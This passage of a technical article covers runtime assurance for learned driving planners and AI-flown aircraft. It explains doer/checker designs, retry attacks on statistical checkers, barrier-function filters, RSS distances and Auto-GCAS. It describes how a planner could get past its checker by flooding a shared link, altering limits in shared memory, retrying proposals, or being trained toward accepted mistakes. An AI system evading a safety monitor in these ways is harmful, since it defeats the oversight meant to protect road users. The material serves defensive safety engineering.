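Applying the test to a robotaxi's torque limiter quickly reveals the drift below 3 N·m that the limiter cannot prevent. It also exposes weaknesses outside the rule. If the network and the limiter share a data link, a malicious network could flood the link so that the command to cut the power never arrives. If they share memory, it could change the limit from 3 N·m to 30 N·m.

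The malicious doer stands in for all the failures that nobody has thought of, so designers can assume one without believing that the network is malicious. Kane and colleagues let an engineer argue that an accidental failure is very unlikely to hit the one weak spot in the design, but only with strong evidence, which is hard to produce for a learned planner. If the planner is trained with the checker in the loop and rewarded for making progress, training will favour whatever proposals the checker accepts, including those it accepts by mistake.

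### When the doer can try again

Many modern planners generate several trajectories and submit another when the checker rejects one. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show how this undermines a checker whose test is statistical, such as a learned network that scores each proposal separately. Let α be the probability that the test accepts a given unsafe action. If the doer submits k actions, all of them unsafe, and the test errs independently on each, the probability that at least one gets through is

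1 − (1 − α)^k

With α = 0.05, this is 5% for a single proposal, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. The result depends on how the test's errors are related. If the test is wrong about either all the proposals or none of them, retrying makes no difference. If its errors never coincide, the probability for ten proposals rises to 50%. A designer who does not know how the errors are related has to assume the worst case, k times α (up to 1).

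The remedy is to certify a whole set of actions at once. For example, suppose the checker measures the distance to a stationary lorry as 90 metres, give or take 10. It assumes 80 metres and accepts any trajectory from which the car could still stop within that distance. The planner can submit a thousand trajectories without increasing the risk, because an unsafe one gets through only if the lorry is closer than 80 metres, and that doesn't depend on the number of attempts. The checker doesn't need to list the set, because a fixed rule that tests one trajectory at a time also defines a set, provided it uses the same distance estimate each time.

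Wan and colleagues prove that the soundness of the set is the right property to control. A set is sound if it contains no action that would be unsafe in the car's true situation, where "unsafe" includes leaving the fallback unable to work. For a single decision, the highest probability of executing an unsafe proposal, over all possible doers, equals the probability that the set is unsound. This is because an unsafe proposal can be executed only if it is in the set, which makes the set unsound, and whenever the set is unsound, a doer that has full information about the true situation can pick an unsafe action from it. Since the theorem covers doers with access to everything the sensors missed, it amounts to a mathematical version of the malicious-doer test.

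For a whole trip, the probability of violating the safety requirement is at most

Γ + Σε + η

- Γ is the probability that the true situation ever falls outside the range that the checker allows for, as when the lorry is at 70 metres.
- Σε adds up, over all the cycles, the probability that the checker's calculation accepts an action that isn't safe throughout that range. It is zero for a fixed rule that engineers have implemented correctly.
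- η is the remaining risk in the evidence from the design stage, such as the proof that the fallback works.

This bound has no term for the doer, so a manufacturer could retrain or replace the doer, even in the middle of a trip, without a new safety argument. The classical guarantee for Simplex is the special case in which the checker knows the state perfectly and Γ is zero. For a car on a public road, Γ is likely to be the largest term, because it contains the perception errors.

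The bound holds only if the doer cannot bypass the checker. The system must execute a proposal if it is in the certified set and otherwise use the fallback, and the doer must have no other route to the actuators. Information from the doer must not enlarge the set beyond what the checker can verify. A rule that skips the check when the planner reports high confidence breaks this condition and is a form of command override. A rule that adds restrictions when the planner reports low confidence is harmless because it can only shrink the set. The National Academies, for instance, suggest that a car should slow down and gather more data when its learned component reports high uncertainty.

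Γ must also hold for every doer, so a figure measured with one planner may not carry over to another. Suppose a team measures the checker's distance errors while the car follows other vehicles at long gaps. If a new planner follows more closely, spray from the vehicle ahead blinds the sensors more often, and Γ rises even though nobody has changed the checker.

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on any checker that works from ambiguous sensor data. Let ᾱ be the probability of certifying an unsound set when danger is present, β the probability of refusing a safe action when it is absent, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the available data distinguish the two situations. Then ᾱ + β + δ is at least 1. Suppose an empty lane and a lane with a stationary lorry look almost alike in heavy fog, with δ = 0.1. If the checker may wrongly allow full speed in at most 1% of cases with a lorry,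 it must refuse full speed in at least 89% of cases without one. The car can still take an action that is safe in both situations, such as driving slowly.

### What Waymo and NVIDIA disclose

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a company post from December 2025, describes what looks like a doer/checker pair, in which a generative model produces the car's trajectories and a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" verifies them. The checker may take some of its information from the doer, because Waymo lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the foundation model that also generates trajectories, and says the onboard system mirrors this model's structure. Waymo does not explain whether these signals can only make a check stricter or can also relax it.

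In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described the layer as a "separate, AI-based safety system" and a "hard backstop". It checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that purely end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. In these systems, one network turns sensor data into driving commands. Axios notes that this position also suits Waymo commercially, since rivals such as Tesla and Wayve are developing such systems.

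NVIDIA's public description is closer to the original Simplex. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes the software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end AI driving system with a parallel "classical safety stack". A diagram in NVIDIA's 2025 product brief shows guardrails choosing between a validated plan from the end-to-end model and a fallback plan from a conventional modular system. In June 2026, NVIDIA described the guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions". The CLA still has a supervising driver, and Constellation Research reported that Mercedes's chief executive called it "a very sophisticated level two system". Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* reports that the driverless European projects on NVIDIA's platform were not yet in full commercial service in October 2026.

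| | Waymo | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Doer | Generative model | End-to-end model |
| Checker | "AI-based" validation layer | Rule-based guardrails |
| Response to a rejected plan | Not stated | Plan from the modular system |
| Integrity level of the checker | Not stated | Not stated |
| Rates of missed and false interventions | Not stated | Not stated |

NVIDIA publishes ratings for other parts. Its safety report lists ASIL D certification for the DriveOS 6.0 operating system and for core development processes, and an assessment of the Orin chip at ASIL D for systematic faults and ASIL B for random ones. The report gives no rating for the driving network. An ASIL D operating system can keep one program from corrupting another, but its rating does not extend to the programs that run on it. In an interview with S&P Global, NVIDIA called the second stack "functionally safe" without naming a level.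 The safety report also describes a perception system with more than 20 neural networks, but does not specify whether the guardrails rely on them.

Neither company reports how many trajectories its planner may submit per cycle. That number hardly matters when the checker is a fixed rule, but with an AI-based checker it could change the risk from 5% to 40%.

### What rating could a learned checker hold?

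A driverless car's planner can stay at QM only if its checker reaches ASIL D, and a learned checker faces the same obstacles to that rating as a learned planner. A very small network with a few numerical inputs might be simple enough to review by existing methods. A large one would realistically be rated QM, which is too low for checking a QM planner.

There is still a good case for a learned checker, because a fixed rule that can compute a braking distance cannot interpret a police officer's hand signals at a collision site. Waymo uses a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, to help its planner with such scenes. A checker without comparable abilities must either leave these hazards to the planner or stop the car whenever one might be present. Whether or not it has an integrity rating, a learned checker that catches even half of the planner's remaining errors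 would prevent crashes.

A learned checker is also easier to test than a learned planner. In the earlier example of a planner that fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, the checker could miss at most one unsafe proposal in 100,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the checker must catch about 300,000 unsafe proposals without a miss. The planner would take about 300 million hours on the road to produce that many, but engineers can generate them in simulation. The result is valid only to the extent that the simulated proposals resemble those the real planner will make, so a new planner may require a new test. If the planner can retry, the allowed miss rate must be divided by the number of attempts.

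The set argument suggests a way to combine a learned checker with a fixed rule. The learned checker can first reject any action it classifies as dangerous, and a fixed rule at ASIL D can then make the final decision. The learned checker can only remove actions from the certified set, so its mistakes can reduce performance but never weaken the rule. Zheng and colleagues suggest using foundation models during development instead, to help engineers write specifications, with independent checks confirming the results before anyone relies on them. Neither approach gives the learned part an integrity rating, so any hazard that only the learned part can detect has no rated protection.

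Waymo mentions hard physical constraints, which would fit a layered design of this kind, but it does not disclose whether a fixed program or a network makes the final decision. If it is a network, the safety case has to rest largely on evidence about the car as a whole. Waymo has such evidence, including a reported more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. But a fleet record cannot be used to separate the checker's contribution from the planner's, and it describes the software versions that drove those miles. A manufacturer that relies on it has to show that it still applies after each retraining, which a rated checker was supposed to make unnecessary.

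## How does the checker decide that an action is still safe?

A checker may accept an action only if the fallback will still work afterwards. Control theory has a general form of this rule that also applies to aircraft and spacecraft.

### Safe now and able to stay safe

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so it hasn't broken a safety rule yet, but nothing can stop it in time. The paper therefore distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that obeys the safety rules now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the vehicle can keep obeying them.

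A state is the list of quantities that determine how the vehicle moves next. For a car approaching a stationary lorry, the distance d and the speed v are enough. If the car can brake at 6 m/s², it needs v²/12 metres to stop, so the safe set contains the states in which d is at least v²/12. At 30 m/s, the stopping distance is 75 metres. A car 40 metres from the lorry at that speed is still in the constraint set, but it will hit the lorry at about 20 m/s even if it brakes fully immediately.

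A set S is forward invariant if a system that starts in S never leaves it. If x(t) is the state at time t, this means:

if x(0) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ 0

Whether a set is forward invariant depends on the controller. For example, a car stays in the set d ≥ v²/12 if it brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops, but soon leaves the set if it holds its speed.

A set S is control invariant if at least one controller makes it forward invariant, using only commands that the vehicle can carry out:

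there is a controller k, with k(x) in U for every state x, that makes S forward invariant

U is the set of available commands, here accelerations from −6 to 2 m/s². A safety envelope must be control invariant, because otherwise the car could be inside it with no command that keeps it there. The largest control invariant set within the constraint set is the viability kernel. An envelope that extends beyond the kernel includes states in which a crash is already unavoidable. A smaller control invariant envelope is safe but makes the checker intervene earlier than necessary.

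Engineers can test for invariance without computing the car's trajectory. Let h(x) = d − v²/12, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. Under mild technical conditions, a theorem by Nagumo guarantees that the set is forward invariant if h never decreases on the boundary. If u is the car's acceleration, h changes at the rate −v − vu/6. On the boundary, only full braking (u = −6) is enough, because it makes this rate zero and keeps the car in the set. With u = −5 at 30 m/s, h falls at 5 metres per second and the car leaves the set.

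### Switching, latching and filtering

Designers who have a control invariant set can enforce it by switching, latching or filtering.

Switching works as in the control cycle described earlier. If the state predicted one cycle ahead is outside the set, the fallback acts for one cycle, and then the checker tests the planner's next command.

Latching keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a full stop, the end of a fixed period or an operator's approval. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter, for example, continues its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

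The difference can matter even in the simple case of the car 77 metres from the lorry at 30 m/s, if the planner keeps proposing to hold the car's current speed. A switching checker brakes, which preserves the 2 metres to spare. When the speed falls just below 20 m/s, one more cycle at constant speed would use slightly less than 2 metres, so the checker accepts the planner's command and releases the brakes for a tenth of a second. It then brakes again, and the car stops 2 centimetres from the lorry. With a latch, the car brakes throughout and stops 2 metres away.

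Rapid alternation between two controllers, known as chatter, wears out actuators and makes the ride unpleasant. A latch prevents chatter by delaying the switch back, but this prolongs every mistake. After one false reading, a checker without a latch might brake for a tenth of a second, while one with a latch that releases only at standstill would stop the car on the motorway.

Filtering changes the planner's command as little as possible instead of replacing it. This is usually smoother because the correction grows gradually as the car approaches the boundary.

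### Finding the nearest safe command

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed a method for this with cars in mind. It describes the vehicle by the equation ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f(x) is how the state changes without any command and g(x)u is the effect of the command u. In the form that Hobbs and colleagues give, the filter solves this problem in every cycle:

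minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all commands u in U

subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

This is a quadratic program, because the quantity to minimise is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear in u. Computers solve small problems of this type quickly. The table explains each term, with values for a car travelling at 30 m/s, 90 metres from the lorry.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
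| u_des | The planner's command | 0 (hold speed) |
| u | The command that the car will execute | To be found |
| U | The commands that the car can carry out | −6 to 2 m/s² |
| ‖u − u_des‖² | Squared difference between the two commands | u² |
| h(x) | Margin left before the boundary of the safe set | 90 − 75 = 15 m |
| L_f h(x) | Rate at which the margin changes if u is zero | −30 m/s |
| L_g h(x) | Change in that rate for each 1 m/s² of acceleration | −5 m/s |
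| α(h(x)) | Fastest rate at which the margin may shrink | 15 m/s, if α(h) = h |

The constraint becomes −30 − 5u + 15 ≥ 0, so u can be at most −3. The planner proposes 0, and the nearest permitted command is −3, half the available braking. At 105 metres the filter would let the planner hold its speed, and at 75 metres it would require full braking.

The designer chooses α, which must be strictly increasing and equal zero when h is zero. The choice determines how early the filter acts. With α(h) = h/2, the filter would start to slow the car at 135 metres instead of 105 and brake more gently at first.

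The function h is a control barrier function if every state in the safe set has at least one available command that satisfies the constraint. Finding such a function is the hard part. The function d − v²/12 works because it accounts for the braking distance. The distance d alone doesn't work, because its rate of change is −v whatever the command, so the acceleration u drops out of the constraint and the filter has nothing to adjust.

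The filter works only while the car can brake at 6 m/s². If the road allows only 4 m/s², the filter requires u = −6 at 75 metres but the lowest value in U is −4, so the program has no solution. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests that detect such conflicts in advance for vehicles with linear equations of motion. Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller for any cycle in which the program has no solution.

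Filtering also enlarges the part of the system that needs a high integrity level, because the solver, the derivatives of h and the vehicle model all belong to the checker. A designer who has to develop the checker to ASIL D may well prefer a simple switch, even though it gives a rougher ride.

Blending is a compromise that needs neither a solver nor derivatives. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, compute the command as

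u = (1 − λ)u_des + λu_b

where u_b is the fallback's command. The weight λ rises from almost 0 far inside the safe set to 1 at its boundary, so the fallback takes over gradually.

### Simulating the fallback

A single formula describes the safe set for a car and a stationary lorry. The aircraft model that Singletary and colleagues use has eight state variables. For systems of that size, the available methods often find no usable formula, or find one that describes a set much smaller than the true safe set.

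The backup-set method replaces the formula with a simulation. It needs a fallback and a small "backup set" of states in which the fallback can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. For a car, these can be the states in which it is stopped in a safe place. For an aeroplane, they can be the states in which it is circling in clear airspace, since it cannot stop in the air.

Let φ(t; x) be the state that the vehicle reaches if it starts in state x and the fallback acts for t seconds. Let C be the constraint set, B the backup set and T the length of the simulation. A state x passes the test if

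φ(t; x) is in C for all t from 0 to T, and φ(T; x) is in B

The simulated path must obey the safety rules throughout and end in the backup set. With switching, the checker accepts the planner's command only if the state one cycle ahead passes this test.

The condition on the end of the path extends a few seconds of simulation into a guarantee with no time limit. Suppose a checker simulates 3 seconds of braking from 30 m/s, with the lorry 65 metres away, and tests only for collisions. The simulated car covers 63 metres without a collision, so the action passes, even though the car is then 2 metres from the lorry and still moving at 12 m/s. With the end condition added, the action fails because the car has not stopped.

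The guarantee follows by induction. When the checker accepts a command, it has confirmed that the fallback works from the next state. When it rejects one, the fallback still works from the present state, because the checker confirmed this in the previous cycle. The vehicle only has to start in a state that passes the check, such as parked.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that the fallback does not have to find a safe path every time. If the system stores each path that passes the test, the vehicle can follow the stored path to the backup set when the fallback fails to produce a new one. The software that searches for emergency manoeuvres could therefore also be an unrated neural network, but the parts that test the path, store it and steer the vehicle along it would still need the high integrity level.

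The simulation tests only separate points, which are up to 3 metres apart at 30 m/s with steps of a tenth of a second. Designers can use finer steps or add a margin to cover what happens between points. A longer simulation lets the checker approve more states, but its later predictions are less accurate.

The method can also reject safe plans. Suppose the planner starts moving into an empty lane 120 metres before the lorry and needs 3 seconds, or 90 metres, to get there. The car would pass the lorry safely, but when it is 78 metres away it is still partly in the old lane, and a checker whose only fallback is braking in that lane has to intervene. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, attribute this problem to judging safety by the fallback's manoeuvre instead of the planner's. Gatekeeper, one of the methods they review, tests several times for switching to the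 fallback. In this example, it could approve 3 seconds of the planner's trajectory followed by braking in the new lane. With a neural planner, the car would have to follow the stored trajectory, because a new output halfway through the lane change might differ from the approved one.

A better fallback can also reduce such rejections. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) presents a method for computing a larger backup set and a controller that keeps the vehicle inside it.

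### A safe distance from a moving car

Unlike a stationary lorry, a car ahead may brake at any moment, so the checker needs assumptions about what other drivers will do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that no car can guarantee to avoid every accident, since a car surrounded by others cannot stop them from hitting it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), instead aims for a car that should never cause an accident and should allow for reasonable mistakes by others. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver assistance systems.

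For one car following another, RSS considers a specific worst case. The front car brakes hard. The rear car takes some time to respond and accelerates in the meantime, then brakes until it stops. The rear car must keep at least this distance:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, d is zero. Here v and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b_min is the least deceleration with which it then brakes, and b_max is the greatest deceleration of the front car. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s²:

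| Part of the formula | b_min = 4 m/s² | b_min = 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered during the response time, vρ | 15.0 m | 15.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating, aρ²/2 | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| Rear car's braking distance from 31 m/s | 120.1 m | 80.1 m |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 56.3 m | 56.3 m |
| Safe distance d | 79 m | 39 m |

If the gap is shorter than d, RSS classifies the situation as dangerous and requires a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. On a road with several lanes, the situation is dangerous only if the cars are also too close sideways, as *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains. A car passing in the next lane therefore doesn't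 trigger braking.

The RSS distance is essentially the backup-set test worked out in advance. The proper response is the fallback, the states in which the car is standing still are the backup set, and a formula derived by algebra replaces the simulation. This makes the rule attractive for a highly rated checker, which only has to evaluate that one short formula. The proof that a car following the rule never hits the car in front is also by induction.

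### What the guarantee assumes

Changing only the assumed braking doubles the safe distance from 39 to 79 metres. At 30 m/s, this increases the gap from 1.3 to 2.6 seconds.

The value of b_min depends partly on the road. On a level road, a car that relies on its tyres for grip cannot brake harder than μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.8 m/s². Braking at 6 m/s² needs a μ of at least 0.61, and braking at 4 m/s² needs 0.41. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists other factors that weaken braking: downhill slopes, where gravity works against the brakes; turning, which leaves the tyres less grip for slowing the car; and worn or overheated brakes. The planner can affect this last factor, since repeated hard braking on a mountain road heats the brakes.

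b_max is a property of the car ahead, and the rear car has no way to know it. If b_max is infinite, the rear car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it stood still, which requires a gap of 95 metres in this example even with b_min = 6. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this too defensive for normal traffic and want regulators to set reasonable values. According to *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, assumes that the other vehicle brakes at no more than 7 m/s². Koopman and colleagues put the usual design limit at about 9.8 m/s² and expect that some cars exceed it. Choosing a value such as 7 or 8 therefore means assuming that drivers ahead will not brake as hard as their cars can.

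A checker in a moving car has to use one set of values for response time and braking at a time, while a researcher analysing traffic can try many. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), which proposes a measure of collision risk, runs 27 combinations of these values and reports no conclusion that depends on a single combination.

The formula also considers only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision before then. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car stops sooner. But the rear car starts to brake half a second later, and it closes in by 1.9 metres before it becomes the slower of the two. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that b_min is less than b_max. Koopman and colleagues add a term to cover it. The error matters most to a designer who tries to shorten gaps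 by estimating how hard each vehicle ahead can brake.

### When an assumption fails

Suppose the car follows at exactly 39 metres, which is safe for b_min = 6, and the front car brakes to a standstill. The table shows what happens if one assumption at a time turns out to be wrong:

| What happens | Distance needed | Result at 39 m |
|---|---|---|
| Every assumption holds | 39 m | The car just avoids a collision |
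| The car brakes at 4 m/s², not 6 | 79 m | Impact at 18 m/s |
| The car responds after 1 s, not 0.5 s | 60 m | Impact at 15 m/s |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s², not 8 | 50 m | Impact at 12 m/s |
| The front car hits an obstacle and stops at once | 95 m | Impact at 26 m/s |

In the cases with weak brakes or a front car that stops too quickly, the car crashes even though the checker's software works exactly as specified. A more rigorous proof would not prevent these crashes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies the RSS model with formal methods, which can confirm that safety follows from the assumptions, but engineers still have to show that the assumptions hold on the road. The formula also assumes that perception measures the distance and speeds correctly.

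A slippery road is less dangerous when it affects both cars equally. If both can brake only at 4 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of only 23 metres and stops 16 metres behind the front car. The danger comes when the front car can brake harder than the rear car. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car that brakes on cleared tracks in the snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

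A checker that always assumed the worst case would make a car useless, because the car would have to leave a very long gap. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate safe distances from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each can brake. They propose dividing the operating conditions into many small regions, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, and using the worst case within each. The proof then holds within a region, but it remains uncertain whether the car has selected the right one.

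This selection becomes part of the checker. If a report of a dry road can shorten the required gap from 79 to 39 metres, the source of that report needs the same integrity level as the rest of the checker. *VLM-CASE* (2026) uses a vision-language model to adapt the envelope, tying the assumed braking to the road surface and adding distance when visibility is poor. The model's output, like any other advice from a network, is harmless only if it can lengthen the required gap but not shorten it.

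An extra margin can absorb small modelling errors. When Singletary and colleagues tested their system on an F-16, for example, the force on the pilot briefly exceeded the set limit by a fraction of a g because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model. Designers can also calculate with a range of possible disturbances instead of a single prediction, and require that the vehicle stay in the safe set for all of them. The guarantee then covers every disturbance in the range, but the envelope is smaller.

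Once the car is outside the safe set, the theorem no longer applies, but the checker still needs a defined response. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller that steers the system back towards the set. For the car that can brake only at 4 m/s², continued braking cuts the speed from 31 to 18 m/s before the impact. Detecting the weak braking beforehand and leaving a longer gap would be better. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car could apply its brakes occasionally to check them. This can reveal a worn or damaged brake, but gentle braking at 2 m/s² gives the same result on a road that allows 4 m/s² as on one that allows 6 m/s².

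## What have flights with AI pilots and automatic ground avoidance shown?

Since 2014, an automatic checker called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) has been able to take control of US Air Force F-16 fighters from their pilots to prevent them from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a web page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers. They happen when pilots pass out under high g-forces, become disoriented, or concentrate so hard on a target that they don't notice the ground.

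Like a checker for a neural network, Auto-GCAS has to judge from the aircraft's motion whether a controller that nobody can fully predict is about to cause a crash. This makes it useful evidence, even though its doer is a human and, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out, it contains no neural network.

### One fixed manoeuvre

The software continuously predicts, from the aircraft's position, its speed and a model of its performance, the path it would follow if a recovery began now. It compares this path with a stored map of terrain heights plus a safety buffer. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested the system, the recovery starts as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g until the aircraft is sure to clear the ground.

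This is essentially the backup-set test with a single fallback. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers chose a fixed manoeuvre instead of computing the best one for each situation because engineers can verify it in advance, it needs little computing power, and pilots learn the same one in training, so they trust it.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto-GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

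### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers ranked their requirements, and put preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues give examples of each:

| Rank | Requirement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | No recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed, during aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow. The pilot can interrupt any recovery. |
| 2 | Do not interfere | No recovery during landing. The pilot can switch the system off or select a lower level of protection. |
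| 3 | Prevent collisions | Recover when the predicted path meets the terrain plus its buffer. Stop as soon as the aircraft will clear it. |

The first rule exists because the checker can cause a crash. If the navigation system wrongly reported that the aircraft was upside down, a recovery could roll it over and pull it into the ground. Auto-GCAS therefore tests its inputs and switches itself off when it cannot rely on them. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an open-source version for other aircraft, summarizes the ranking: the system does nothing unless it can confirm both that the danger is real and that it is helping.

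The second rule comes from experience with pilots, who switch off a system that keeps interrupting them and then have no protection. During development, one pilot predicted that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision ahead, would probably be enough to make pilots switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16 with a lift, whose doors may reopen for no reason but must almost never close on a person.

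### Measuring what counts as a nuisance

Older ground avoidance systems only warned the pilot. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) list three weaknesses of these systems: they are prone to false alarms, they cannot help an unconscious pilot, and a conscious pilot may misread the warning or respond with the wrong manoeuvre. Automatic recovery removes the last two weaknesses but makes a false alarm much more intrusive.

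In 1995, researchers ran a flight study to find out how early a recovery could start without annoying the pilot. Pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing and their anxiety, which helped identify runs where they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

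The researchers measured the result as "time available", the time left until the last moment when a full recovery would barely clear the ground. By their criterion, a recovery that starts with less than 1.5 seconds available is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

Earlier work had used height above the ground, which is a poor measure because the right height depends on how fast the aircraft is descending. The student's aircraft was losing about 900 feet per second, so 1.5 seconds was equivalent to 1,350 feet. In a shallow descent at 100 feet per second, 1.5 seconds is equivalent to only 150 feet. A fixed height would be too late for the first aircraft or far too early for the second.

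The F-16 pulls up hard, so the checker can wait until an alert pilot would have acted and still keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. With a gentler recovery, the checker would have to start earlier and would interrupt more safe flying. Lyons and colleagues describe an acceptable recovery as "aggressive and timely". Pilots who fly very low on purpose can select a mode with smaller buffers, which gives fewer false interventions but less protection. After tests in 2010, engineers made unnecessary interventions even less likely by adjusting the predicted paths, the recoveries and the buffers, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

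Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The researchers also warned that a pilot who trusts the system too much could fly closer to the ground than before, using two arrows on the display that move together as a recovery approaches. The designers assumed that pilots would fly exactly as they would without the system.

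### The record so far

Lockheed Martin's undated page credits Auto-GCAS with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The FAA VAIL Project reports that no F-16 with the system had flown into the ground in more than eight years of use. Such crashes used to cause most F-16 pilot deaths, so this record is strong evidence that the system works.

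The development tests provide more evidence of its reliability. According to Air Combat Command, they included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. If the test dives were typical of real ones, this supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most about one in 560 fly-ups. That would not quite meet the limit for the industrial protection system described earlier, which could miss only one demand in 1,000.

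Auto-GCAS can prevent a crash only if it starts a fly-up. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. The remaining 2% is about ten times the failure rate that the tests allow. The do-no-harm rules probably account for some of this gap, since the system cannot prevent a crash when it switches itself off.

### AI pilots and safety trips

The US Air Force Test Pilot School has let neural networks fly a real fighter, the X-62A VISTA. This modified two-seat F-16 can imitate the handling of other aircraft and run experimental flight software. According to The Air Current, it is protected by a system of "safety trips" that engineers first proved in the late 1990s. The trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, they disengage the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and hand control to a human safety pilot.

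The school upgraded the aircraft's computers for machine learning in 2022 but left the trips unchanged. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that this was "hugely important" because the team was giving the aircraft to "completely unproven robots". He said every test had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. He also described a trip as disconcerting, because things still seem to be going wrong for a moment before they slowly improve.

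These networks flew in Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights in less than a year. In 2023 the X-62A flew simulated dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. The aircraft started with defensive manoeuvres and later flew nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

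The pace of these changes is the programme's best evidence for separating doer and checker. The team could hardly have changed so much between so few flights if each new version of the controller had needed the full verification of flight-critical software.

The flights show much less about how often the networks made dangerous mistakes. Twenty-one flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Kohler gives no count of automatic trips. The statement about safety pilots also covers only the dogfights. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft would close 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, which leaves a safety pilot very little time to notice and correct a wrong turn.

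### Hazards of a supervised wingman

The trips keep the aircraft within its own limits, but a network that flies near other aircraft also has to avoid hitting them. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) analysed a hypothetical flight test in which a network flies a wingman into formation with a human-piloted lead aircraft. They used STPA, a method in which analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in context, including commands from parts that work as designed.

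The analysis starts with a diagram of who controls what. At the top level are the ground station, the lead aircraft, the wingman and any other aircraft nearby. Inside the wingman, the network sends its command to a runtime assurance filter, which passes the result to a selector. The safety pilot's controls lead to the same selector, which sends one of the two commands to the aircraft. Three layers supervise the network:

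| Layer | What it covers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime assurance filter | Distance to the lead aircraft, and a geofence (a boundary that the aircraft must not cross) | Changes the network's command as little as possible |
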